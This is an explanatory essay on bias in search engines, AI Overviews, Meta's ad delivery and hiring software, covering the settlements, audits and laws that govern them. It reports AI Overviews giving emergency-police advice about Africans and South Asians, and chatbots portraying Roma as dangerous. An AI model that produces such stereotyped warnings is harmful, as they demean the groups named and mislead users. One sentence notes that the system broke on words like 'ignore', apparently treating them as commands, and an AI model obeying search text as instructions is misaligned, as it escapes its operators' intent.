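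Critics who accuse companies of ethics washing would expect them to focus on answers that could embarrass them if made public, and the evidence on dialect is consistent with that. But it is equally consistent with Hofmann and colleagues' explanation that raters can only correct the prejudice they see. Readers could distinguish between these explanations if companies reported paired tests of decisions in their system cards, including tests with bad results. An employer choosing a model to rank applicants would learn more from the gap in interview rates between two dialects than from a score of 99.7% on BBQ.

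## Is a search engine answerable for bias it finds on the web?

Search companies have a defence that makers of hiring software lack, because other people wrote the pages a search engine finds. In 2004, when an antisemitic site was the first result for "Jew", Google posted a notice saying its employees' beliefs did not influence the ranking. The company explained that the word on its own often appears in antisemitic writing, and declined to remove the site.

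Part of this defence is that a company answering billions of queries a day would have enormous influence over public opinion if it hid lawful pages because it disliked them. Companies also argue that people judge a search engine by whether it finds what they were looking for, so a ranking that ignored their interests would be less useful.

*Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), by the American information scholar Safiya Noble, rejects the defence that a search engine only reflects the web. Her work on the subject began in 2011, when she typed "black girls" into Google and found pornography on the first page. Noble argues that a search engine is never neutral, because its owner decides what comes first. Google already let advertisers pay for places above the ordinary results, so it didn't treat the order as fixed, and it could have had people check first pages for slurs and degrading pictures.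 She also objects to blaming the people who write the pages or type the searches. By the time her book came out, changes to Google's algorithm had altered the most common results for "black girls", which suggests that the company could have changed them earlier.

Noble's examples are single searches, so they can't show how much of the bias Google added. If pornographers had written most of the pages containing the words "black girls", a ranking that only counted words would have produced much the same results. Noble could reply that a Black girl who searches for people like herself sees the same page either way. That is a good reply on whether Google should have changed the results, but it doesn't show where the bias came from. To find that out, researchers need something to compare the results with.

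### Reflection and amplification

A search engine reflects an inequality if its results match an outside benchmark, and amplifies the inequality if its results are more unequal than the benchmark. For pictures of people at work, the obvious benchmark is the share of workers in each job who are women.

In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), Kay, Matuszek and Munson compared the share of women in the first 100 Google images for each of 45 occupations with American employment statistics.

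| Occupation | Women in the job | Women in the pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chief executive | 27% | 11% |
| Author | 56% | 25% |
| Telemarketer | 50% | 64% |

Google's image results showed even fewer women among chief executives than there were in reality. A large majority of the authors pictured were men, although most authors were women, and most of the telemarketers pictured were women, although half of telemarketers were men. But these were some of the worst cases. For nearly half of the occupations, including engineers and pharmacists, the share of women in the pictures was within five percentage points of the statistics. On average, an occupation with equal numbers of women and men would have had about 45% women in its pictures. Google's results therefore mostly reflected the workforce, but they slightly exaggerated stereotypes and slightly underrepresented women.

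A ranking can amplify an inequality without containing any rule about sex. Suppose a search engine has 10,000 pictures of chief executives, 27% of them women, and shows the 100 with the highest scores. The scores follow a bell curve, and pictures of men score three-tenths of a standard deviation higher on average. Women would then make up only about 14% of the pictures shown, because a small difference in average scores produces a large difference in the share of each group's pictures that reach the top.

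Users may cause such a difference themselves. Kay and colleagues found that people gave higher ratings to image results that fitted the stereotype of the job. A search engine that learns from what users like could therefore amplify the stereotype. This supports the companies' claim that results follow users' interests, but it also supports Noble, because companies choose whether their products learn from those preferences.

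The amount of bias attributed to a search engine also depends on the benchmark. If women are 27% of chief executives, 15% of those pictured on the web and 11% of those in the search results, then the web accounts for 12 points of the shortfall and the ranking for four. Outsiders can look up women's share of chief executives and count their share of the results. Their share of pictures on the web is much harder to get, because it requires a fair sample of everything the search engine has indexed. Google is therefore in the best position to measure how much its ranking adds to the shortfall.

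*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault et al., *Nature*, 2024) gives some idea of what the web contributes. The study covered 3,495 social categories, such as "nurse" and "friend", in more than a million images from Google, Wikipedia and the film database IMDb, and in billions of words of text. Gender bias was consistently stronger in images than in text, for categories associated with women as well as those associated with men. Women were also more underrepresented in images than in text, US census data or the public's estimates. Since Wikipedia and IMDb don't use Google's ranking, Google can fairly say that it didn't create all of the bias.

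The pictures can also change what people believe. In one of Kay and colleagues' experiments, people estimated how many women worked in an occupation, looked at image results that the researchers had manipulated, then estimated again. The pictures accounted for about 7% of the second estimate. Someone who had guessed 30% and then saw results with 80% women would move to about 33.5%:

(0.93 × 30%) + (0.07 × 80%) = 33.5%

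That shift is small, but people see search results all the time. Guilbeault and colleagues asked about 450 Americans to look up occupations on Google. Those who searched for images ended up with more biased beliefs about who does each job than those who searched for text, and the effect lasted at least three days. The experiment compared pictures with words, so it doesn't show how much harm a skewed ranking does. But it suggests that a company bears more responsibility when it puts a row of pictures above the text.

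Google's results for "CEO" later improved. Feng and Shah (2022), in *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?*, suspected that the improvement was superficial. To test this, they searched for ten occupations on Google and three foreign search engines, with and without extra words. The results for "CEO" roughly matched the share of women in the job, but fewer women appeared when the researchers added "United States".

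The benchmark can't explain the difference, because the employment statistics were already American. But the longer query may have found different pages, and nobody outside Google knows whether its engineers had adjusted the results for "CEO" or the web had changed. Either way, users who typed two more words got less of the improvement. Feng and Shah also showed that a search engine could reorder its results to reduce the gap for any occupation, so Google didn't have to fix queries one at a time.

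### How Google makes an AI Overview

Google can less easily blame bias in its AI Overviews on the people who wrote the web pages, because its own system writes the answer.

The system first decides whether a search should get a summary. It retrieves pages that seem relevant, often by running several related searches as well as the one the user typed. A language model then writes an answer using the user's query, passages from those pages and standing instructions. Finally, the system adds links to sources and applies safety checks, some of which may also come earlier. Google doesn't publish the full details.

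Bias can enter at any of these steps. The system may retrieve a prejudiced page, or the model may add a stereotype it learned in training. A safety check may treat a search about one group as an emergency and a search about another as casual conversation. Google can blame the web only in the first case, and its own system still chose the page.

When AI Overviews gave absurd answers soon after their launch in May 2024, Google (2024) blamed several kinds of error. On some questions there was little good material, so the system relied on satire that another site had republished as if it were serious. It also took jokes from discussion forums, such as advice to use glue to keep cheese on a pizza. In a few cases, it misread a page. The satire and the jokes were on the web, but users would have been much more likely to recognise them as jokes on a comedy site or a forum than in a summary that rewrote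 them as advice.

The system can also misunderstand the search itself. In May 2026 AI Overviews broke when users typed words such as "disregard" or "ignore", according to Tom's Guide's *Don't search 'disregard'* (2026), probably because the model treated the word as a command instead of a word to look up. "I'm alone with an Indian" is similarly hard to interpret. It isn't a question, so the model has to guess what the user wants, and its guess may depend on who the other person is.

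Google's links let users check an answer, but few people use them. *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (2026) cites research that found users visit a source in only about 1% of cases. The sources aren't always good, either. Common Sense Media, which reviews media for families, checked 2,100 of Google's citations for *Google's AI Search is failing kids* and found that 29% led to sites where anyone can post, such as Reddit and YouTube.

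A German court ruled that Google could be held responsible for an AI Overview after two publishers complained that it had linked them to scams, NDTV's *Google Ai Overview* reported in June 2026. According to That Privacy Guy's blog post *I asked Google's AI who threatens the world*, the accusations did not appear in any of the sources, and Google argued that users could click through and check. The court replied that the summary was Google's own content, written "in its own words and according to its own structure".

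The court's distinction seems right for bias as well. There are good reasons not to hold a librarian responsible for the content of a racist book they fetch for a reader, who may need it for research or want to argue against it. Those reasons don't excuse a librarian who reads the book and then advises the reader to call the police.

### A white doctor or a Black doctor

In late July 2026, users noticed that Google answered "is it ok to only want a white doctor?" differently from the same question about a Black doctor. Katie Miller, a political adviser and former press secretary to Vice President Mike Pence, called the result "peak woke". Google replied on X that the answer seemed to be "picking up particular web pages for this specific search", and that its teams would work to improve it. It added that Gemini didn't respond the same way when asked directly.

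Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026) found this amusing because Google was arguing elsewhere that its search results were "works protected under the Copyright Act". Google therefore blamed other people's pages for results that it claimed as its own work when somebody copied them.

Google's explanation is still plausible. Researchers have written a lot about why some Black patients prefer Black doctors, often because of past mistreatment, while pages about patients who insist on a white doctor tend to discuss racism towards hospital staff. A system that summarised both sets of pages accurately would give two different answers. Google's comparison with Gemini also supports its explanation, because if a similar model gives a more even answer without those pages, the pages are a likely cause.

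People also disagree about whether the two questions deserve the same answer. Some think a preference for a doctor of one's own race is as acceptable for one race as for another, while others think a history of discrimination matters. An answer that explained this disagreement would have served users better than two answers that each took a side, and it would have shown them where the difference came from.

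### "I'm alone with a..."

Google couldn't explain the next case the same way. On 20 August, Tangermann and Christian reported the emergency advice about Africans and Indians. Euronews, summarizing tests by Futurism and HuffPost, later wrote that a search about being alone with a Briton returned advice to make tea. Other users compared religions and nationalities. Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim* describes screenshots that showed advice to leave or call 911 if the user felt unsafe around a Muslim, while an Israeli was described as "an individual, just like anyone else".

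The same day, conservatives made the opposite complaint. Pariseau (2026) wrote in *Call 911?* that Google had suggested calling 911 about being alone with a Christian or a white person. Her employer, the Media Research Center, campaigns against what it sees as liberal bias in the media and at technology companies. One of its vice presidents accused Google of "DEI-ing" its search engine again.

Google acknowledged on X that day that the results "aren't what they should be" and said it was working on improvements. It also said that results varied a lot between searches and that the "inconsistent warnings aren't unique to any one group".

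On 23 August a French comedian, Alicia C'est Tout, posted a video that spread widely. She typed that she was alone with an Italian, and the summary began with advice to enjoy the Italian charm, then added that she should trust her intuition if she didn't feel safe. When she changed "Italian" to "Algerian", the new summary gave the number for the police and another for emergency text messages by its second sentence, according to Saliou (2026), in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude*.

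Two days later, *Avec un Marocain, Google conseille la police* (2026), an article on the French-language site Bladi, described the same contrast in AI Mode, Google's conversational search tool. The tool described a friendly meeting when the other person was a Spaniard, but mentioned danger and displayed emergency numbers when the person was a Moroccan. By 26 August, HuffPost was no longer getting the same results from its earlier prompts. Gemini now asked for more context or replied in general terms.

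The conflicting screenshots could all be genuine. Imagine that 1,000 people each search once for "an Algerian" and once for "a Briton", and that Google warns about the Algerian 60% of the time and the Briton 20% of the time. About 480 people will see a warning only for the Algerian:

0.6 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 480

Another 80 will see a warning only for the Briton and could sincerely report that Google is biased against the British. Now suppose Google warns about each 40% of the time. About 240 people will see a warning only for the Algerian, and about as many will see one only for the Briton. Both groups would have equally shocking screenshots, even though the system had no bias between the two nationalities.

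Telling these situations apart requires counting the answers. With rates as different as 60% and 20%, about 25 searches for each nationality would usually be enough. There seems to be no public count from before Google changed the answers, and it is too late to make one now. The searches would also have had to be comparable. *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* describes an audit in which Google's results differed more the farther apart the searchers were. Common Sense Media got materially different answers 43% of the time when it repeated a single history question.

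The reported results are nevertheless unlikely to be pure chance. Several newsrooms in different countries found warnings mainly for people from Africa and South Asia, and friendly advice mainly for Western Europeans. There were exceptions, such as HuffPost's search about a Haitian, which produced the sensible answer that a person's nationality makes no difference. But if the warnings had been random, exceptions should have been about as common as results that fit the pattern. Reporters may have been less inclined to publish exceptions, which is another reason counts would have been useful.

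### A safety flag or a stereotype

Google told Futurism that the word "alone" had triggered a safety flag, according to *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (Drecksler, 2026), which summarises Futurism's reporting. This defence differed from the one in July because a safety flag is part of Google's own system. There is good reason to have such a flag, since someone who types "I'm alone with a man who won't let me leave" may need the number for the police at once, and could die if the system withheld it until the danger was certain.

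The explanation fits some of the evidence. Drecksler reported that a search about someone from Virginia Beach, an American city few people associate with danger, also produced a warning. The warnings about Christians and white people fit it too. But "alone" was also in the searches about the Briton and the Italian, so the word can't explain why those users got answers about tea and charm. Something else must have affected either how often the flag went off or what the model wrote afterwards.

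The test by the French technology site Next suggests that the bias came from what the model had learned. Saliou repeated the comedian's experiment on Gemini as a standalone chatbot, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, using a range of nationalities and ethnic groups. To varying degrees, all three gave more favourable answers about the Western nationalities she tried than about several African ones. All three presented Roma people as dangerous. Saliou attributed this to a common form of racism that few people recognise.

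If chatbots from three companies shared the pattern, a single bad web page or a fault in Google's ranking is unlikely to have caused it. Google could say, with some justification, that it had the same problem as its competitors. But the chatbots may have searched the web before answering, so the test doesn't fully separate what the models had learned from what they found online.

Of the three products, only Gemini responded directly to the bare statement "I'm alone with a...". The other two gave a comparable answer only when Next turned the statement into a question, so the test doesn't show which product was most biased. It does show that a product can avoid some of these answers by not guessing what the user means. Google Search could have shown ordinary links or asked whether the user was in danger, whatever nationality the user mentioned.

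The defence that the bias comes from the web is therefore weakest here. The models probably learned from racist writing to connect some nationalities with danger, and Google didn't write it. But Google chose the model and the safety flag, and decided to answer a search that was a statement rather than a question. It published the result in its own words at the top of the page.

### How general was the repair?

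Google fixes AI Overviews partly by waiting for people to find mistakes. In AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results*, a Google representative said that some "oddities" were inevitable among billions of queries a day, and that the company used such examples to improve its systems. This approach is reasonable for faults nobody could foresee, but it is largely unclear from the statement how far each improvement extends beyond the example that prompted it.

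At least one earlier repair was narrow. An investigation found that Google's AI summaries gave the normal ranges for liver tests without mentioning that the ranges depend on age, sex and ethnicity. In January 2026, Google removed the summaries, but only for specific phrases that people had flagged, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). Google's block on the label "gorilla" was similarly narrow.

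The reports from August give a patchy record of what changed and when:

| Search | Answer | Date of report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alone with someone of a given nationality, in English | Neutral after Futurism contacted Google | 23 August |
| Alone with someone from Virginia Beach | Still a warning | 23 August |
| Alone with a Moroccan, in AI Mode | Danger and emergency numbers | 25 August |
| The searches HuffPost had tried earlier | A request for context or a general reply | 26 August |
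| Alone with a Muslim | "completely normal, safe" | After Google's statement of 20 August |

Google's repair did more than block one or two phrases, since it changed the answers for many nationalities within days. But Google seems to have designed the first version to address the specific complaint. If it had corrected how its system treated the word "alone", the warning about Virginia Beach should have gone too. The comedian's video appeared on the day Drecksler reported that the English searches had become neutral, which suggests that the change took longer to reach French. This evidence is weaker, because the comedian may have recorded the video earlier and AI Mode isn't the same product as AI Overviews.

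Some of the improvement may have come from news coverage rather than from changes Google made. Islam Channel reported that the new answer about Muslims mentioned the controversy over AI Overviews. Before 20 August, the system could probably find few pages about being alone with a Muslim. A few days later there were many, and most of them explained that the warning was racist. A system that summarised this coverage would give a better answer to the reported searches even if Google had changed nothing, but the coverage would not improve its answers to searches that no journalist had written about.

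A fair test would use searches in several languages that didn't appear in the news, such as ones about sharing a lift, a taxi or a hostel room with people from different countries. Testers would also have to check that the system still gave emergency numbers to people who described a real threat. Google could remove every racist warning by removing the safety flag, but that would leave those people worse off. There appears to be no public test of this kind.

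Google hasn't explained whether it changed the flag, gave the model new instructions or retrained it. It also hasn't said how often such searches produced a warning before August. Groups that received little attention in the coverage would be the hardest cases for the repair. Next had found that all three chatbots treated Roma people as dangerous, and it isn't clear whether Google's changes addressed that.

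## Do lawsuits and laws change products where promises did not?

Nobody outside Google could make it explain how it had repaired its AI Overviews. Meta had less freedom with its advertising system, because the US Justice Department brought a discrimination case against it, and the 2022 settlement led to numerical targets supervised by a court. Researchers had measured the bias before the case and tested the repair afterwards, so the case is the best available evidence on whether legal force achieves more than a published principle.

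### How a neutral advertisement gets a skewed audience

An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, such as every adult in North Carolina, and a budget. Facebook then decides which of those people see the advertisement. Each time it has a space to fill on someone's screen, it runs an auction among the advertisements aimed at that person, and it usually sets the bids on the advertisers' behalf. The highest bid doesn't always win. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, gave the formula that decides the winner:

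total value = (bid × estimated action rate) + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Facebook's prediction of how likely a person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on a link. If a timber company bids $2 per click on a job advertisement, and Facebook predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women would click, the advertisement is worth 4 cents when shown to a man and 2 cents when shown to a woman, ignoring the quality score. A rival advertisement worth 3 cents for everyone would lose every auction for a man and win every auction for a woman. In practice rivals' bids vary, so the split is rarely that complete, but a modest difference in predicted interest can still keep most women from seeing the job.

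Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on advertisements to find out whether this happened. They first ran identical advertisements with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Those with the smallest budgets reached audiences more than 55% male, and those with the largest reached audiences less than 45% male. This fits the theory that other advertisers pay more to reach women, so an advertiser with a small budget loses the auctions for them.

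The content of an advertisement mattered much more. An ad for bodybuilding went to an audience that was over 75% male and one for cosmetics to an audience that was over 90% female, although the researchers had asked for the same mix of adults for both. Most of the difference came from the picture. When they swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the audiences reversed within an hour, while men's and women's click rates hardly changed.

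That suggested that Facebook's software was classifying the pictures itself instead of waiting for data on who clicked. To check, the researchers made pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but a computer could read the image. Facebook still showed the invisible pictures of stereotypically male subjects to more men than those of stereotypically female subjects.

They then advertised 11 kinds of job, with five pictures for each, to the same people at the same time and with the same budget. In the most extreme cases, the people who saw the advertisements were 90% male and 72% white for timber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. The audiences for housing advertisements differed little by sex but ranged from 51% to 72% Black.

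Facebook doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people they reach, so the researchers took names from North Carolina's voter records, choosing white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others, so they could infer race from where each advertisement appeared. They ran each housing advertisement a second time with the regions swapped between the two groups, in case people in one city preferred cheaper homes.

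These percentages describe only the researchers' own advertisements, so they don't measure how unevenly Facebook delivered housing or job advertisements in general. An audience that is 60% Black also doesn't prove by itself that Facebook skewed delivery, since more of the Black voters on the list may have used Facebook. The difference in audience between advertisements that competed for the same people under the same conditions is good evidence, because only Facebook's delivery system could have produced it.

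### From the housing charge to the settlement

Facebook's first changes limited how advertisers could target users. In 2016, ProPublica had shown that advertisers could exclude users from housing advertisements by "ethnic affinity". In a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups, Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age, sex or postcode. According to Claims Journal (2022), the Justice Department later pointed out that this settlement had not addressed delivery, which is how Facebook's own system selects who sees an advertisement within the advertiser's chosen audience.

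Restricting advertisers' targeting may even have given the delivery system more influence, because an advertiser who can't narrow an audience leaves more of the choice to Facebook. In the test with invisible pictures, the gap between the male and female versions was about 4 percentage points when the researchers targeted a limited list of users and about 14 when they targeted all American adults.

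In March 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development charged Facebook with breaking the Fair Housing Act. Facebook replied that the department had "no evidence" that the company's ad delivery system caused discrimination. In separate litigation, Facebook had argued that advertisers were "wholly responsible" for where and when their advertisements appeared. That argument resembles the search companies' argument that other people wrote the pages, and it fails for a similar reason, since Facebook chose who saw each advertisement.

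Facebook chose to have the charge heard in federal court, which brought in the Justice Department. The department sued in June 2022 and announced a settlement the same day. The department's announcement, *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, lists the terms. Meta had to stop using a tool that found people who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, and build a system to reduce differences by race, ethnicity and sex in the delivery of housing advertisements. If the department found the new system inadequate, it would take Meta to trial.

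Meta also paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act and a trivial sum for a company of its size. The threat of a trial and the court's supervision must have mattered far more. In 2021, between the charge and the settlement, Facebook publicly promised that its products would "treat everyone fairly", but Meta (2023) introduced the new system only in January 2023, after more than a year of work with the two departments. Meta might have built something similar without the case, but it had little reason to hurry, because people who never saw an advertisement couldn't complain about missing it.

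### The Variance Reduction System

Meta called its repair the Variance Reduction System. The system compares the people who could have seen an advertisement with the people who did. Suppose men receive 45% of all the advertisements that Meta shows to the eligible audience, and women 55%, but 60% of the views of a particular housing advertisement go to men. The variance is half the sum of the two differences:

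½ × (|45 − 60| + |55 − 40|) = 15 percentage points

Meta would have to move 15 of every 100 views from men to women to close the gap. Meta makes the same calculation for race with four groups (Black, Hispanic, white and other), after estimating each user's race from their surname and postcode.

The system takes these measurements repeatedly while an advertisement runs. If women have received too few views, it raises the advertiser's bid for users who are likely to reduce the gap and lowers it for others. The software that adjusts the bids doesn't receive the user's sex or race. It works from a numerical summary of the user and has learned from past data which adjustments reduce the gap.

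In a letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out the targets the two sides had agreed on. The table shows the share of housing advertisements with more than 1,000 views that had to stay within each limit.

| Largest permitted gap | By April 2023 | By August 2023 | By December 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex, 10 points | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5 points | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% |
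| Estimated race, 10 points | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5 points | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% |

The companies' AI principles contain no such numbers. The targets are lenient, though, since they allow almost one advertisement in five to exceed even the wider limit for race.

An outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, had to verify the results. Meta proposed and paid the firm, and the Justice Department had to consent to the choice. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, Meta had to provide any information needed to check compliance, and the court could settle disputes about what information that covered. Imana and colleagues report that Guidehouse received totals from Meta every four months and recalculated the variances. It ran no advertisements of its own and had no direct access to Meta's internal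 data, so it could catch arithmetic errors more easily than false data.

### What happened when outsiders tested it

Imana and colleagues tested the system without Meta's help by running the same advertisement twice, once labelled as housing, which switches the system on, and once without the label. The advertisements were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service, because Meta might have rejected a real housing advertisement without the label. Each ran for a day with a budget of $20, and the researchers made 36 comparisons, half by race and half by sex.

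The system reduced the racial variance from more than 10 points to less than 10 in all 18 comparisons, and to less than 5 in 15 of them. The variance by sex had less room to fall because it was already below 5 points in 15 of 18 comparisons.

The researchers had to estimate the eligible audience, so they averaged the audiences that the system itself produced. This makes the system look somewhat more accurate than it may be. But the estimate can't explain why the share of Black viewers for the hair product advertisement fell from between 60% and 65% to about 43% once the system was on.

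The same advertisement also allowed a rare comparison between what Meta was obliged to do and what it had only promised. Meta had volunteered to use the system for job and credit advertisements, but the settlement set no targets for them. When the researchers labelled the hair product advertisement as a job or credit advertisement, 55% to 60% of its viewers were Black, much closer to the result without the system, and the variance stayed above the 10-point limit for housing. The same system had a much weaker effect on the same advertisement when no court could check the results.

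The finding rests on a single product shown to three audiences, and Meta had never said it would meet the housing limits elsewhere. Still, it is better evidence than most about unenforced promises, because it doesn't require guessing anyone's motives. Meta was already using the method, but it appears to have chosen a looser limit where it was free to set its own.

On average, advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people when the system was on, and advertisers paid 12% more for each person reached. In four of the six comparisons for the hair product, fewer people in both groups saw the advertisement, so the system had narrowed the gap partly by showing it to fewer people in one group without showing it to more in the other. Landlords might accept slightly higher prices, but showing fewer housing advertisements to one group does not help people in the other find a flat.

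The researchers' experiment shows that the settlement's aim didn't require advertisements to reach fewer people. They divided the same $20 equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men and ran four small campaigns. In the vast majority of comparisons, this reached more people in each group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. Most advertisers don't know the race of their audience, so Meta would have to divide the money for them, and a budget set explicitly by race might itself draw legal objections.

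### Meeting the target without meeting the purpose

The settlement counted the number of times Meta showed an ad rather than the number of people who saw it. If the eligible audience were half men and half women, and Meta showed an ad for a flat once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the variance would be zero because each sex would have received 100 views.

The targets also gave every advertisement the same weight, so Meta could have met the wider target for race without fixing the largest 19% of advertisements. Imana and colleagues estimated that the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views, based on a sample of nearly 33,000 political advertisements, the only kind for which Meta publishes suitable figures. There is no evidence that Meta exploited either gap, but the reports to Guidehouse weren't designed to show whether it had.

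The Justice Department's complaint alleged discrimination by religion, disability, family status and national origin as well as by race, colour and sex, but the repair covered only sex and estimated race. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, Ebadolahi (2025), of the civil rights organisation Upturn, objects that the repair also ignored combinations of the two, so an advertisement could pass both tests while reaching few Black women. Ebadolahi would extend the duty to advertisements for education, insurance and health care, and would count the people reached.

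These are good reasons to write better targets, but they don't show that the targets were useless. Outsiders could identify the gaps because the settlement defined its terms. A promise to "treat everyone fairly" is too vague for anyone to calculate how narrowly a company has met it.

### After the court's supervision

The settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026. In September, a Meta help page recorded by ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' online documents, still advised advertisers about rejected advertisements for jobs, housing and financial products. The special categories therefore remained in place after the settlement. Meta had also widened one of them in January 2025, from credit to financial products in general. But a category can restrict what advertisers choose without correcting what Meta's auction does afterwards. It isn't publicly clear whether the Variance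 Reduction System still runs on housing advertisements or how large a gap it now allows.

The U.S. Department of Justice's page on the case lists five reports by Guidehouse, the last updated in December 2024. The department may be less interested in such cases than it was in 2022. Part of its complaint relied on disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice can be unlawful because it harms a group, even if nobody intended it to. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to make enforcing that doctrine a low priority. So legal pressure can weaken without any change in the law, just as a company can rewrite its principles.

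The American targets covered only advertisements shown in the United States. In Europe, the campaign group Global Witness ran job advertisements without targeting either sex, and found that Facebook showed mechanic jobs mostly to men and preschool teaching jobs mostly to women. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta had discriminated by sex in showing job advertisements to Dutch users, and that it should have monitored and corrected its algorithm. That October, France's Defender of Rights also found that the system discriminated indirectly, and gave Meta three months to report what it would do.

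Meta disagreed with the French decision. Neither body can order the company to change its system or fine it for refusing, so a complainant who wants to force a change has to go to court. The rulings are more useful than another set of principles because an independent body examined evidence and decided a particular practice broke the law. But they set no numerical limit like the one in the American settlement and appointed no reviewer to check whether delivery improved.

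### Hiring software in court and under audit

Private lawsuits can move slowly, as the case against Workday shows. Many large employers use Workday's software to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023 after more than 100 employers that used the software had rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday denies discriminating and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

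In July 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers using its software if the software rejected applicants for them. The ruling matters for other AI suppliers, which often leave responsibility for fairness with their customers. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the claim of disparate impact continue. In May 2025 she allowed that claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Workday had told the court that its customers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period concerned.

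Those rulings decided who could sue and on what grounds, not whether the software was biased. Mobley still has to show that the software led to the rejections, since older applicants could have been rejected for other reasons. But the case may produce evidence that no voluntary report would, because courts can compel companies to hand over internal documents and data. The lawsuit also doesn't depend on a federal agency's priorities.

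New York City tried to produce such evidence without a lawsuit. Since July 2023 it has enforced a law that requires employers to commission an independent bias audit each year before using certain automated hiring tools. Employers must publish how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race and each combination of the two, and tell candidates that they use it. The law sets no limit on the gap in selection rates between groups, so an employer can publish a large gap and keep using the tool, although the figures might help a rejected applicant sue.

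Employers can also decide that the law doesn't apply to them. It covers a tool only if the tool replaces or substantially assists human judgement, so an employer can say that its recruiters give the score little weight. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but outsiders could not tell which.

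New York City mostly relied on complaints to enforce its law on hiring software, but applicants rarely know that software has scored them, and the city received two complaints in two years. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The law is still binding, but employers that ignored it had little to fear, much like companies that break their own AI principles.

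Records from the screening company pymetrics showed that even an honest audit can miss bias if it combines results from too many jobs. Audits would reveal more if audit laws required separate results for each type of job.

### The European duties that have not yet started

The European Union's AI Act goes further on paper. It classes AI used for recruitment as high-risk, expressly including systems that place targeted job advertisements, so it could cover the kind of ad delivery that the Dutch and French bodies criticised. Companies that supply high-risk systems must examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination and take steps to prevent them. They must also keep technical records, test accuracy and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

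These duties were meant to apply from August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices. Supporters of the delay argued that companies couldn't comply before the technical standards were ready. That concern is reasonable, because neither a duty nor a promise to prevent bias can be checked without a test. But the delay leaves hiring software without the Act's specific checks for 16 months longer than planned. Until then, Europeans must rely on ordinary discrimination law, under which they first have to discover that something went wrong.

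The Act doesn't set a maximum gap between groups either. Standards may supply methods for measuring the gap, but a company could still choose a measure on which its product does well. A regulator that can demand the records and challenge that choice would improve on Microsoft's internal Standard, under which the company's own reviewers do both.

### Why the law seldom reaches an insult

Housing and employment laws protect access to a home or a job, so they hardly apply when an AI Overview advises calling the police about an Algerian. General web search isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The German court that held Google responsible for a summary did so over false accusations against two publishers, but an individual Algerian could not easily show that the advice was about him.

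The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer, since it requires very large search engines to assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. But the company makes the first assessment, and the Act sets no limit on how often a stereotype may appear. A stricter law would require officials to decide which descriptions of people are unacceptable. The US government had trouble defining "ideological" bias even for products it was buying, and a rule covering everything a search engine publishes would raise much more serious questions about free speech.

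Publicity has worked faster than lawsuits where users can see the harm. Google changed many of its summaries within days, and the companies named in the Gender Shades study greatly improved their face-analysis software without a court order. Meta's new system came nearly four years after the housing charge, but the settlement set a limit that outsiders could use to measure the repair. Google has published neither a limit nor an error rate for its summaries about Algerians.
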